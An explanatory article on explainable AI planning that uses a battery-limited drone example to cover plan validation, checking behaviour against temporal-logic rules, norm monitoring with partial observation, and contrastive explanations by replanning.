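# Explainable AI Planning: explaining an autonomous agent by comparing its behaviour with its tasks and rules

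## Plans, tasks and rules, and what there is to explain

Explainable AI Planning (XAIP) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to explain what planning programs and autonomous agents do. Such a program might schedule ships, steer an underwater vehicle or run part of an electricity network, and the people responsible for the result often want to know why it chose a particular course of action. XAIP explanations mostly compare the behaviour with something a person can state: the agent's task, a rule it should follow, another course the person would have taken, or the person's own understanding of the situation. Other explanation methods describe the system's internal workings, such as which parts of a neural network respond to which features of an image.

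Planning programs are already used where mistakes can have serious consequences. In the doctoral thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2026) lists among their applications energy grids, self-driving cars, warehouses, air traffic control, search and rescue, and healthcare, and calls explaining such systems one of the planning community's major challenges.

### The planning problem

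A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and the available actions, each with its effects and the conditions under which the agent can take it. Usually there is also a cost to keep low, such as time, money or fuel. A planner is a program that searches for a plan, which is an ordered or timed list of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The planner works from a model, which is a written description of the states, actions and costs. In machine learning, "model" usually means the trained network, but a planning model is a text that a person can read.

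Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey of the field, put this compactly. At the centre is a transition function δ, which takes an action and a state and returns the next state together with a cost:

δ(action, state) = (next state, cost)

A plan π is then a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that turns the starting state into the goal state when the agent applies them in order. Its cost c(π) is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. The survey adds a property τ that the solution should have, such as soundness (the plan reaches the goal) or optimality. On this account, an explanation is meant to show the person who asked for it that the plan has the property τ. Some agents instead follow a policy, which maps every state to the action to take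 there.

A plan is what the agent intends to do, while its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions it actually went through. The two can differ, for example if the wind picks up.

### A drone with eleven units of battery

A small invented problem makes the definitions concrete. A drone stands at its base, H, with 11 units of battery. It must photograph three sites, A, B and C, and return to H. It can fly these legs, in either direction:

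| Leg | Battery cost |
|---|---|
| H–A | 2 |
| A–B | 2 |
| B–C, across a school | 3 |
| B–C, round the school | 5 |
| C–H | 3 |

There are no other legs, and taking a photograph costs nothing. The operator has one rule: never fly over the school.

A state here records where the drone is, how much battery it has left and which photographs it has taken. The condition for the action "fly from H to A" is that the drone is at H with at least 2 units of battery, and the effect is that it is at A with 2 units fewer. With four places, twelve battery levels (0 to 11) and eight combinations of photographs, there are at most 4 × 12 × 8 = 384 states. A computer can easily handle that many, but every further site doubles the number of photograph combinations, so planners search selectively and people soon struggle to keep track of the states.

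The tour that uses the least battery while taking all three photographs and returning home is the loop H–A–B–C–H across the school, which uses 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10 units. Going around the school instead raises this to 2 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 12. The drone could also avoid the stretch between B and C by flying to B and back the way it came, then to C and back, but that uses 8 + 6 = 14. Any tour that obeys the rule therefore needs at least 12 units, one more than the battery holds, so the drone cannot take all three photographs, return home and obey the rule on a single charge.

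The drone's task, meaning what it has to achieve, is to take the photographs and return. The ban on flying over the school is a rule, or norm: a requirement on how the agent behaves, which it can break. The drone cannot fly 12 units on a battery of 11, but it can fly over the school. In the model, the crossing is an ordinary leg of 3 units, so a planner that uses this model and keeps the total low will return the 10-unit loop. That loop is a valid plan in the model, even though it breaks the rule. An engineer could delete the leg from the model, but the planner would then report only that no plan exists, and the operator would not learn that the school was the reason. It is better to keep the rule separate from the model, so that what the drone must not do isn't confused with what it cannot do.

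### "Always" and "eventually"

A program can compare an agent's behaviour with its tasks and rules only if someone has written those tasks and rules down precisely, as a specification. Specifications are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences.

Take a trajectory with steps numbered 0 to n, and a plain statement p that is either true or false at each step. Then

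- G p ("always p", with G for "globally") holds at a step if p is true at that step and at every later one;
- F p ("eventually p", with F for "finally") holds at a step if p is true at that step or at some later one.

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the operator's rule becomes G ¬school, which means that at every step the drone is not over the school. The three photographs become F photoA ∧ F photoB ∧ F photoC. G and F can each be written using the other. For example, G ¬school means the same as ¬F school, or "not eventually over the school".

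The requirement that the drone return home is written F G atH, "eventually, always at H". It means that from some step onward the drone stays at H, which on a finite record is equivalent to ending there. The simpler formula F atH, "eventually at H", would not work because the drone starts at H, so every trajectory satisfies it at step 0.

In the tour over the school, the drone's positions at steps 0 to 5 are H, A, B, over the school, C and H. It takes the photographs at steps 1, 2 and 4 and is at H at the last step, so the trajectory satisfies the whole task. However, the trajectory breaks the rule G ¬school at step 3. A program can check any trajectory this way without knowing how the agent made its decisions.

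### How XAIP began

The immediate prompt for work on explainable planning was a programme mostly about machine learning. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for research on explainable AI. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) recounts that early AI systems reasoned by logical inference over more or less readable symbols and could produce a trace of their steps as the basis for an explanation, but were expensive to build and brittle. Machine learning worked better but was harder to understand, and DARPA concentrated its funding there because it considered those components the most opaque. One of the programme's two challenge areas was autonomous systems, with drone simulators among the candidate test environments. DARPA expected that explanations in this area might also cover planning modules, but the main focus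 was to be policies learned by trial and reward.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a four-year programme that began in May 2017. It had eleven teams building explainable learning systems and another working on the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha wanted users to be able to answer questions such as "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?"

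Those are natural questions to put to a planner, and three planning researchers at King's College London said so the same year. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argued that planning was well placed to meet the needs behind DARPA's programme, which they gave as trust, interaction and transparency, because planners already work from models that people can read. Their paper is a roadmap, organised around six questions that a planner should be able to answer. With the drone's operator doing the asking, they come out like this:

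- Why did you do that? (Why fly to A first?)
- Why didn't you do something else, that I would have done? (Why not go round the school?)
- Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?
- Why can't you do that? (Why not all three photographs and no school?)
- Why do I need to replan at this point? (A gust has cost the drone 2 extra units.)
- Why do I not need to replan at this point? (A gust has cost it 1 extra unit, and the 10-unit tour had exactly 1 to spare.)

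"Why did you do that?" can mean different things, and the system has to work out which is intended. It may be a request for the later step that an action serves. Fox and colleagues give an example from electricity supply, where a planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The benefit comes only at the evening peak, when the load is too high for the network to be reconfigured, and the connection is hard to guess from the action itself. In a short plan, the questioner can see such links unaided, so the question more likely means "I would have done something else".

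The paper answers the fifth question with the example of an underwater vehicle carrying out an inspection. The vehicle's software kept a list of the facts on which the rest of the plan relied. At time 215 the vehicle observed that waypoints 32 and 36 were not connected after all, and the plan had it travelling between them at time 401. The software could therefore report which fact had changed and which later action was no longer possible, well before the vehicle got there.

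"Why can't you do that?" is the hardest of the six. A program may prove that no plan exists by trying every possibility, but Fox and colleagues call it extremely challenging to turn such a search into a short and transparent argument. For the drone, the argument is simply that 12 is more than 11. In other cases, the program may not even be able to prove that no plan exists. Sarwar points out that planning is undecidable in general for hybrid systems, which mix discrete actions with continuous change, so a plan may still exist when a planner fails to find one.

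The roadmap rests on two worked examples and no experiments with users, and it acknowledges that there is no clear way to define a good explanation. It gave the subject a name and a list of things to build. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017), a parallel proposal from the same year, described a robot that carries out a mission alone and is then debriefed. The robot should be able to explain the choices it made while planning, report what it did, and explain where events departed from the plan, all in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

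The first workshop followed in Delft on 25 June 2018, at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), the field's main conference. Pat Langley and Daniele Magazzeni were among its chairs. The call for papers, on ICAPS's page *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018), included questions about why a plan is correct or good, as well as others such as "why is this taking so long?" The invited speaker, David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory, observed in his abstract that all eleven projects in DARPA's programme were about machine learning, so it "could have been called XML rather than XAI".

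ICAPS (2022) still invited papers under the name XAIP. By the July 2023 meeting in Prague, the name had changed to Human-Aware and Explainable Planning (HAXP), and ICAPS's *HAXP* (2023) also records a merger with a workshop on recognising plans, activities and intentions. The series continued under the new name, and Vasileiou (2026), in *Call for Papers*, counts the 2026 edition as the ninth. According to ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026), that edition met in Dublin on 28 June, and its scope now includes reinforcement learning, the prediction of human behaviour and large language models. The research itself is still called XAIP.

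### The algorithm, the model and the plan

An explainer can tell the drone's operator about the algorithm, the model or the plan. For the algorithm, it can describe which branches the search opened, in what order, and which it abandoned. For the model, it can point out that B and C are 3 units apart going across the school and 5 units apart going around it. For the plan, it can describe how the drone flies a loop and crosses the school once, between B and C.

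Chakraborti and colleagues use this division to sort the literature, and they match each kind of explanation to the people who ask for it. Accounts of the algorithm serve the people who design planning algorithms, who can use an interactive picture of the search tree, for instance, for debugging. Explanations through the model serve end users and, in part, the people who write models. Most XAIP work is of this kind, because one can judge a plan against the model without knowing which planner produced it. Descriptions of the plan are most useful when the plan is too long to take in and has to be summarised. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the division to introduce planning methods to a neighbouring field.

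One way to explain a decision is to describe the algorithm that made it. Planners rarely try every sequence of actions. Many use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the states with the best estimates first. Suppose the drone's planner estimates the length of the shortest flight that would collect the missing photographs and end at H, ignoring the battery. The drone is at B and has photographed A and B. The estimate is 3 if it moves on to C and 8 if it turns back to A, so the planner picks C.

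If the operator asks why the drone flew over the school, the answer that the heuristic value was better is true but does not help them. The estimate for C counts only what lies ahead, so it is 3 whether the drone gets there by the lawful leg or the forbidden one.

A better answer uses the figures in the model. The drone reaches B with 7 units left, and it needs 3 to get home from C. If it flies across the school, it reaches C with 4 units. If it flies around the school, it reaches C with only 2 and is stranded. The operator can check each figure against the table of legs, and may well decide that the drone should have skipped a photograph.

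In the 2019 slides *Model-Based Reasoning for Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Magazzeni calls the appeal to the heuristic the "quick (and useless) answer". It is useless because, as Fox and colleagues had already noted in the roadmap, someone who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that they think the system has and they lack. Gunning and Aha draw a similar lesson from the early logical systems, whose summaries of their inner workings did not give users a sufficient explanation. This also weakens the roadmap's argument that planners have an advantage because programmers, at least, can follow how each choice comes about. A programmer's understanding does not help the operator, and Fox and colleagues concede that linear programming, though thoroughly understood, yields results that are hard to explain without an appeal to authority.

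The argument from readable models is stronger. Planning researchers have mostly followed McDermott's maxim that a model should contain "axioms, not advice". The model describes which actions are possible and what they do, and the planner chooses among them. The model therefore applies equally well to plans the planner never considered. Anyone can take the operator's preferred route, check the conditions of each action, add up the action costs and compare the total with that of the planner's route.

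In one of the roadmap's examples, two planetary rovers have to collect samples and pictures, and the plan has Rover0 take a rock sample. If a user asks why Rover0 was chosen, the obvious answer is that it can then transmit the rock data, but the user could already see that in the plan. Fox and colleagues replanned several times and got only partly satisfying answers before they found the reason in the problem's description. Rover0 cannot reach the soil, and only Rover1 carries the right camera for the picture, so the rock sample is the only job Rover0 can do.

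An explanation based on a model can't cover what the model's writer left out. The drone's model contains only distances and a battery, so it represents the crossing only as the more efficient leg. To capture the operator's objection, someone has to write the rule G ¬school alongside the model and check the drone's trajectory against it.

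## Checking behaviour against tasks and rules

A person can see without help that the drone's six-step flight crosses the school at step 3, but a plan with hundreds of actions or a log with thousands of entries needs a program to check it. The program may compare a plan with the model to find out whether the plan would work, or a trajectory with a specification to find out whether the agent did what it was supposed to do.

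### Validating a plan

Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, a program that checks plans against models written in PDDL, the planning community's standard language. They built VAL for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans, and later extended it to help people who plan space operations.

VAL starts from the initial state and goes through the plan's actions in order. Before each action, it checks that the action's conditions hold in the current state. It then works out the next state by removing the facts that the action makes false, adding those it makes true and updating quantities such as the battery level. The plan is valid if every check succeeds and the final state meets the goal.

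On the loop that goes round the school, the drone leaves H with 11 units of battery and has 9 at A, 7 at B and 2 at C. The last action, "fly from C to H", requires the drone to be at C with at least 3 units. The drone is at C but has only 2 units, so the plan is invalid.

In its simplest mode, VAL would report only that this plan had failed. A more detailed setting would name the flight from C to H as the failed action. Howey and colleagues considered even that of limited use, because an action can have many conditions and fail on just one of them, as when a factory machine cannot start because nobody has switched it on. They therefore added repair advice, which identifies the unmet condition. In this plan, the battery must be at 3 or more, but it is at 2. The person who wrote the plan can then change it and try again. The advice generally states what must be true, but not which actions would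 make it true.

Some conditions have to hold throughout an action, and checking the start and the end isn't always enough. A sample condition in the VAL paper is t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for every t between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1, so VAL has to find where such an expression crosses zero. Howey and colleagues needed this for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charged from solar power while several activities drained it.

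A validator can also contain mistakes. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that VAL's code contains many speed optimisations, which make it hard to confirm that the program interprets PDDL as its designers intended.

VAL would accept the loop across the school, because the ban on crossing is not in the model. The ban needs a separate check.

### Evaluating a formula on a finite record

To check a rule, a program first labels the steps of the trajectory, for example with photoA at step 1 of the drone's flight and school at step 3. A plain label is true at the steps that carry it, and the truth of a longer formula follows from the truth of its parts.

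Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, set out the definitions for records that come to an end. Besides G ("always") and F ("eventually"), their operators include:

- X p ("next p") holds at a step if there is a next step and p is true there;
- p U q ("p until q") holds at a step if q is true then or later, and p is true at every step from now until just before q.

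For example, ¬photoC U photoB means that the drone does not photograph C before it photographs B. The drone satisfies this, because it photographs B at step 2 and C at step 4. The end of the record matters most for X, because the last step has no next step, so X p is false there whatever p is.

A simple way to evaluate G is to work backwards. G p holds at the last step if p does, and at any earlier step if p holds there and G p holds at the following step. The operator's rule, G ¬school, is true at steps 5 and 4 but false at step 3, and therefore false at every earlier step. Because it is false at step 0, the trajectory violates the rule.

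### The status of a rule at each moment

This gives one result for the whole flight. Brindise and Langbort wanted to answer questions about particular moments, such as which rules the agent is following at step 3 and which are irrelevant then. Much of the earlier work instead infers general rules from behaviour and describes trajectories as a whole.

The user chooses a starting step t₀ and a step t to ask about, which may be t₀ itself or any later step. If a rule has the form p → q ("if p, then q"), then p is its precondition. Other rules have no precondition. At step t, a rule is

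- **violated** if it is false on the record from t₀ to the end;
- **active** if it is true on that record, any precondition is true at t₀, and what happens from t onwards still matters to the rule;
- **satisfied** if t is the last step at which it is active;
- **inactive** if it is true on the record from t₀ but is not active at t.

A rule can be inactive because its precondition did not hold or because the agent has already done what the rule requires. A step marked "satisfied" also counts as active.

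For the drone's flight, with step 0 as the starting step, the statuses are:

| Rule | 0: H | 1: A | 2: B | 3: school | 4: C | 5: H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F photoA | active | satisfied | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| F photoB | active | active | satisfied | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| F photoC | active | active | active | active | satisfied | inactive |
| F G atH | active | active | active | active | active | satisfied |
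| G ¬school | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The last row shows the rule as violated even at step 0, before the drone has broken any rule. The status at each step depends on the whole record from t₀, including later steps, so a single crossing makes the rule violated at every step. To find the crossing, the user asks about the inner part of the rule, ¬school, using each step in turn as the starting step. This part is violated only when the starting step is 3.

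An operator often needs to ask about the parts of a rule. In Brindise and Langbort's main example, an agent walks through a muddy yard into a house, under the rule that if it eventually goes inside, it must eventually wash. Judged from step 0, the rule is satisfied at step 0 and inactive from step 1, although the agent goes in at step 8 and washes at step 11. Brindise and Langbort admit that this output is not very intuitive. If the operator wrote the drone's task as the single formula F photoA ∧ F photoB ∧ F photoC, it would likewise count as satisfied at step 0, before the drone had photographed anything, and inactive from step 1. The table therefore has a separate row for each photograph.

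Brindise and Langbort's algorithm splits each formula into a tree, with plain labels at the tips, and works out the statuses from the tips upwards. For a tree of depth L and a record of n steps, it needs at most on the order of 2^(L+1) × n² operations. Choosing what to ask is harder, because every combination of rule part, starting step and queried step is a possible question. They suggest looking first at the starting steps where a status changes to active or violated.

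### What a pass proves

Every check of this kind assumes that the record shows what the agent did and that the formula expresses what someone wanted. If the record satisfies the formula, we conclude that the agent behaved as desired. Either assumption can be false, and even when both are true, passing the check may prove less than it seems to.

Suppose the operator adds the rule G(rain → X atH), which says that whenever it rains, the drone must be at H at the next step. On a dry day the drone keeps this rule whatever it does, so keeping it is no evidence of how the drone would behave in the rain. The status of the whole rule does not reveal this, because a rule that begins with G is active at every step as long as the agent keeps it. If the operator asks about the inner part, rain → X atH, its status is inactive from every starting step, which shows that the rule was never tested during the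 flight.

Checking the record before a flight is over can give misleading results. At step 2, F photoC is false, though the drone may be about to fly to C, and G ¬school is true, though the drone is about to break it. A monitor that runs during the flight therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided". From the record alone, it can confirm an "eventually" rule or reject an "always" rule during the flight, but it can't reject the first or confirm the second until the flight is over. If the monitor also has the model, it could warn before take-off that the drone will either fail at part of its task or break the rule, because no lawful tour fits into 11 units of battery.

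With a deadline, an unfulfilled obligation can be rejected sooner. In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan study norms that come into force when some condition becomes true and stay in force until a deadline, with a sanction for any violation. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) points out that an agent can appear to meet a deadline through something it did before the norm applied. Suppose the operator radios at step 3 for a fresh photograph of A. The formula F photoA, checked from step 0, is satisfied by the old photograph from step 1. The formula G(request → F photoA) counts only photographs taken from the request onwards, and the drone fails it.

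### Actions that the monitor did not see

The record often shows only part of what the agent did. A log that stores the drone's position once a minute could miss a crossing that takes thirty seconds. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) studies how a monitor can fill in such gaps by working out which actions are consistent with what it observed.

In their example, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may enter an office that another occupies. Every robot moves at every step, and only some corridors have cameras. Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. Robot 1 moves to b in view of a camera, while robots 2 and 3 move to a unseen. Both break the rule, because robot 1 was in a when they set off, but a monitor that relies only on its cameras detects neither violation.

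At the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving a for b, so robot 3 must have moved directly from e to a. Criado and Such call this an identified violation because the monitor can work out the exact move. Robot 2 started in d, from which corridors lead only to a and e. Both offices were occupied, so either move was forbidden. The monitor can conclude that robot 2 broke the rule but cannot tell which way it went. They call this a discovered violation.

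If the monitor observes a forbidden act even once, that proves a violation, but it can conclude that an agent kept a prohibition only if it has complete information about what the agents did at that step. It needs the same information to conclude that an agent violated an obligation, whereas observing the required act once proves that the agent fulfilled it. In all other cases the verdict is "unknown".

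Criado and Such tested two versions of the method. Full reconstruction goes through every combination of moves that the unseen robots could have made and keeps the moves common to all of them. This soon takes too long, so approximate reconstruction considers each robot's possible moves separately. They simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots moving at random, and measured the share of violations that the monitor detected:

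| Corridors with cameras | Observed moves only | Approximate: identified | Approximate: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

The two versions did about equally well in buildings small enough for full reconstruction. In small randomly generated problems with several norms and interdependent actions, full reconstruction did 21% better on average. All these results come from simulations in which the monitor's model was correct and only the agents' actions changed the state, so the figures would probably be lower in real buildings.

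The same reasoning works for the drone. Suppose the monitor has no record of the drone between B and C. The drone had 7 units at B and later arrived home by way of C. Going round the school would have taken 5 + 3 = 8 units, and going back through A and H to reach C would have taken 7 + 3 = 10. Only the crossing, at 3 + 3 = 6, was within the 7 units it had. This conclusion depends on the accuracy of the table of legs, and a strong tailwind could make it wrong.

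### The school on a Sunday

Now suppose that the record is complete and the drone crosses the school on a Sunday. It violates G ¬school just as it would on a Monday. If the operator only wanted to protect the children, the formula is stricter than intended. The verdict is then correct, but it misleadingly suggests that the drone did something the operator wanted to prevent.

The obvious repair is to write the exception into the rule: G(¬sunday → ¬school). Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, also handles exceptions this way, making the general prohibition conditional on the exception not applying. But the school may hold a fair on a Sunday, and it is empty in August. The calendar is only a substitute for what the operator cares about, and a better rule would depend on an event, such as children being present. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference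 in Logic Programming* similarly contrasts a parking ban from 10 am to 5 pm with one that runs from the start of any rainfall until 15 minutes after it stops. Rules based on events fit their purpose better, but someone has to detect the events.

Under the Sunday rule, harmless behaviour counts as a violation. A wrongly written rule can also let bad behaviour pass, and nothing in the output flags it. The formula F atH, which the drone satisfies before it has moved, is a small example. A larger one comes from a dispute about whether LTL can express legal rules at all.

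### Can LTL express legal norms?

Legal rules often include duties that arise only after someone has failed in another duty. For example, the operator might add that a drone that does cross the school must report it afterwards. A flight that doesn't cross the school is then fully compliant. A flight that crosses it and later reports the crossing is weakly compliant, meaning that a later act has made up for the violation. A flight that crosses it without reporting is a plain violation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds such duties in that act, for instance in Article 20.

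Governatori doubts that LTL can handle them. His test case is an invented privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three provisions:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

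Suppose a company with no court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses its collection, but does not mean the company ever had permission to collect it. Collecting the medical information therefore remains illegal.

Governatori translates the act into LTL by writing "forbidden" as "always not", so a ban on collecting medical information becomes G ¬medical. In most logics of obligation, "permitted" means "not forbidden", which here becomes ¬G ¬medical, or F medical. He therefore uses F for permission, but leaves open whether that is appropriate. He adds a new operator for violations that are made good by a later action.

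With these translations, the company's conduct satisfies every formula. The third provision becomes two conditionals. One is G ¬personal → G ¬medical, intended to mean that if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information. But the company did collect personal information, so G ¬personal is false and the conditional is true whether or not the company also collected medical information. The other, F personal → F medical, is true because the company collected both. Governatori sees such paradoxes as a reason to think that LTL is unsuitable for real norms.

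Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "You may do it" does not mean "you will eventually do it", so formulas that confuse the two were bound to give strange results. They instead describe the trajectories that belong in each class, using ordinary LTL (with ∨ for "or"):

- **Fully compliant:** G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
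- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
- **Violating:** F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

Every possible trajectory falls into exactly one class. The company's conduct is classed as violating because at some step the company collects medical information without an order. Alechina and colleagues also show that Governatori's new operator can be defined in ordinary LTL. They acknowledge that their own formulas simplify the act, since "destroy" should mean that nobody reads the data before it is destroyed, and a real law would set a time limit.

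The reply shows that a program can use LTL to tell lawful conduct from unlawful, but Alechina and colleagues did some of the legal reasoning themselves before they wrote the formulas. The act makes the collection of medical information depend on *permission* to collect personal information, and they replaced that permission with a court order, the only thing that currently grants it. If a legislature added a second ground, such as the patient's consent, someone would have to work out the consequences and rewrite all three formulas. Governatori's demand that a formalism represent permissions directly is therefore still partly justified for anyone who maintains a body of rules. Solda, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) combine a temporal logic with a logic of obligation, and show how to convert a useful part of the result into LTL efficiently. People could then write the norms in the combined logic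 and use programs to check them in LTL.

Another problem is matching each violation with the action that makes up for it. If the drone crosses the school twice and files one report at the end, it satisfies G(school → F report), though the operator may have wanted two reports. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes a related weakness in early formal systems, which recorded that a violation had happened but not which norm was violated.

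### Broken, but why?

Even when the record is complete and the rule is well written, the check shows only that the drone broke G ¬school at step 3, not why. The record would be the same if the planner never had the rule, if it had the rule but gave the photographs priority, or if the drone's map showed the school in the wrong place.

In the office building, Robot 2 had to move and both offices it could reach were occupied, so it could not avoid breaking the rule. Criado and Such note that their monitor detects violations but does not determine who is responsible for them, and that an agent left with only forbidden moves may be a sign of badly designed norms.

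Rule statuses can narrow down the possible explanations for an agent's behaviour. Brindise and Langbort constructed three car journeys, each 90 steps long, with 21 rules and 54 possible labels. At the same moment in each journey, the car moves into the left lane and slows down. They used the rules triggered at that moment to identify the car's situation, which was different each time. In one journey the car was low on fuel and about to turn left, in another it had entered a construction zone, and in the third another vehicle had left it too little following distance. The statuses are much easier to read than the raw labels, but the journeys were invented, and Brindise and Langbort did not test the method with users. The rules that applied also need not be the reasons the car slowed down. A car that braked in the construction zone because of a faulty sensor would produce the same statuses.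 Brindise and Langbort suggest that, for some agents, future versions could take account of the agent's aims by using its internal estimates of how good each action is.

The operator can't tell from the record alone whether the drone had a good reason to break the rule, because that depends on what else the drone could have done, and the record covers only what it did.

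## Why this plan and not another

The operator can find out what else the drone could have done by naming an alternative and having the planner work it out. Someone who asks "why did the drone fly over the school rather than round it?" already has an alternative in mind. This is a contrastive question, "why A rather than B?", where A is what the plan contains and B, called the foil, is what the questioner expected or would have preferred.

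A good answer depends on the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was supposedly asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed them rather than leaving them alone.

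Krarup and colleagues studied what people ask about plans by showing 15 people from outside the planning field animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, parcels travelling by truck and aeroplane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. Of the 168 questions the participants wrote down, 151 were contrastive questions about decisions in the plan, and only 11 were "what" or "how" questions. For two of the videos, participants were told to ask only about such decisions, which favours this result, but for the video without that instruction, 65 of 67 questions were still "why" questions. Participants often didn't state the foil, the alternative they were comparing the decision with. In those cases, Krarup and colleagues read "why did it do A?" as "why A rather than not A?", so the share of contrastive questions partly reflects how they sorted them.

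They sorted the 151 questions into seven kinds, each of which amounts to a demand on an alternative plan:

| Why is action A … | Times asked | What the alternative plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 | leave A out |
| used at this point, rather than action B? | 35 | use B at this point |
| not in the plan, rather than included? | 17 | include A |
| before action B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 | keep to the opposite order |
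| outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 | use A only within the period, if at all |
| at this time, rather than a certain amount earlier or later? | 6 | include A, but only before or after the new time |
| not used within a certain period, rather than used then? | 2 | use A within the period, and elsewhere if needed |

### Planning again with the foil

The method of Krarup and colleagues has five steps.

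1. The user chooses a kind of question and fills in the actions and times.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint φ, which the original plan does not satisfy.
3. The program writes the constraint into the model. If Π is the original planning problem, this gives a restricted problem Π × φ, and every plan for it is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ.
4. The same planner solves the restricted problem. The result is the hypothetical plan, which the program checks against the original model with VAL.
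5. The program shows the two plans and their costs side by side, and highlights the actions that it has added, removed or moved.

Step 3 is called compilation. It makes the constraint part of the model, so the planner needs no changes and people can keep using one they already trust. The program also needs no information about how the user pictures the problem, as long as the user and the planner use the same names for actions and objects.

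The operator asks why the plan includes the flight across the school rather than leaving it out, which is the most common kind of question. To compile this question, the program adds a new fact, notCrossedBC, which is true at the start and which the goal requires to be true at the end. It also gives the action "fly from B to C across the school" an extra effect that makes the fact false. No action can make the fact true again, so a plan that includes the crossing cannot reach the goal.

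This rules out one action in one direction. The planner can still route the loop backwards, H–C–B–A–H, and cross the school from C to B for the same 10 units. The operator would see this in the hypothetical plan and could then forbid the other direction. Krarup and colleagues designed the method for such exchanges. The user can add constraints one after another, as in Π × φ₁ × φ₂, or go back to an earlier version of the problem and try something else.

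With both directions forbidden and 11 units of battery, the restricted problem has no solution, because every tour that avoids the school needs at least 12. With 12 units, the planner returns the 12-unit loop round the school. The original plan still uses 10 units with the larger battery, and the two plans differ only between B and C. Avoiding the school therefore uses 2 more units, and the operator can decide whether that is worthwhile. With 11 units, the operator learns only that the program of Krarup and colleagues obtained no plan. Finding out which demands conflict requires a different method, based on minimal conflicts.

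A hypothetical plan is more useful when the reason for an action is hard to see. In the main example of Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, put pallets on shelves in a plan that takes 20 minutes. After preparing shelf 1, Tom drives to shelf 2, where it has no work to do. If the user forbids this move, the hypothetical plan takes 23.5 minutes, and Tom stands in Jerry's way at shelf 1 and has to deliver the second pallet in Jerry's place. In the original plan, Tom drove to shelf 2 to let Jerry through. The program only marks the actions that differ, so the user has to work out why they matter.

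Adding an action that the user suggests can produce an unhelpful answer. When the user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, the planner has Tom prepare it and then carry on as before, which takes 23 minutes. But a user who suggests an action usually expects it to serve some purpose. Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a longer compilation that marks every fact resulting from the suggested action, directly or through later actions, and requires the goal to include one of the marked facts. The planner then found a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. Preparing the shelf now contributes to the goal, but only through an unnecessary stop.

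To replace one action with another, the program keeps the plan up to the action being replaced, carries out the user's action instead and plans again from there. Suppose the original plan has the robot Tom prepare shelf 6, but the user wants Tom to pick up a pallet there instead. Both robots would then be carrying pallets. No shelf is ready to receive one, and a robot cannot prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet, so the task becomes impossible. This shows that the user's suggestion fails after this beginning, though it might work in a plan that started differently.

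Users will only ask several questions if the answers come quickly. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 problems from planning competitions, and usually gave the planner three minutes for each question. It found no plan for 86 of them. For the rest, the median extra planning time was below 4 seconds on every problem. They also asked up to 12 questions in a row about each of 30 other problems, and for 20 of these the planner still found a plan that met all 12 constraints. Random questions may be easier or harder than the ones people would ask, so these figures are only a rough guide to real use.

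### Systems with continuous change

Sarwar extends the method to hybrid systems. In the thesis's main example, a car has to travel at least 30 units of distance and stop. The actions raise or lower its acceleration one unit at a time, while its speed and position change continuously. If the car is still accelerating at a speed of 100 or more, the engine explodes. The planner must therefore choose both the actions and their timing, and a small delay can change everything that follows.

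Sarwar distinguishes eight classes of question. Five resemble those of Krarup and colleagues: the user can replace an action, bar it, require it to come before a certain time, require it to come after a certain time, or question the order of the actions. The other three are about quantities:

- Why does this action occur so many times?
- Why does the plan take so long?
- Why does the plan have so many actions?

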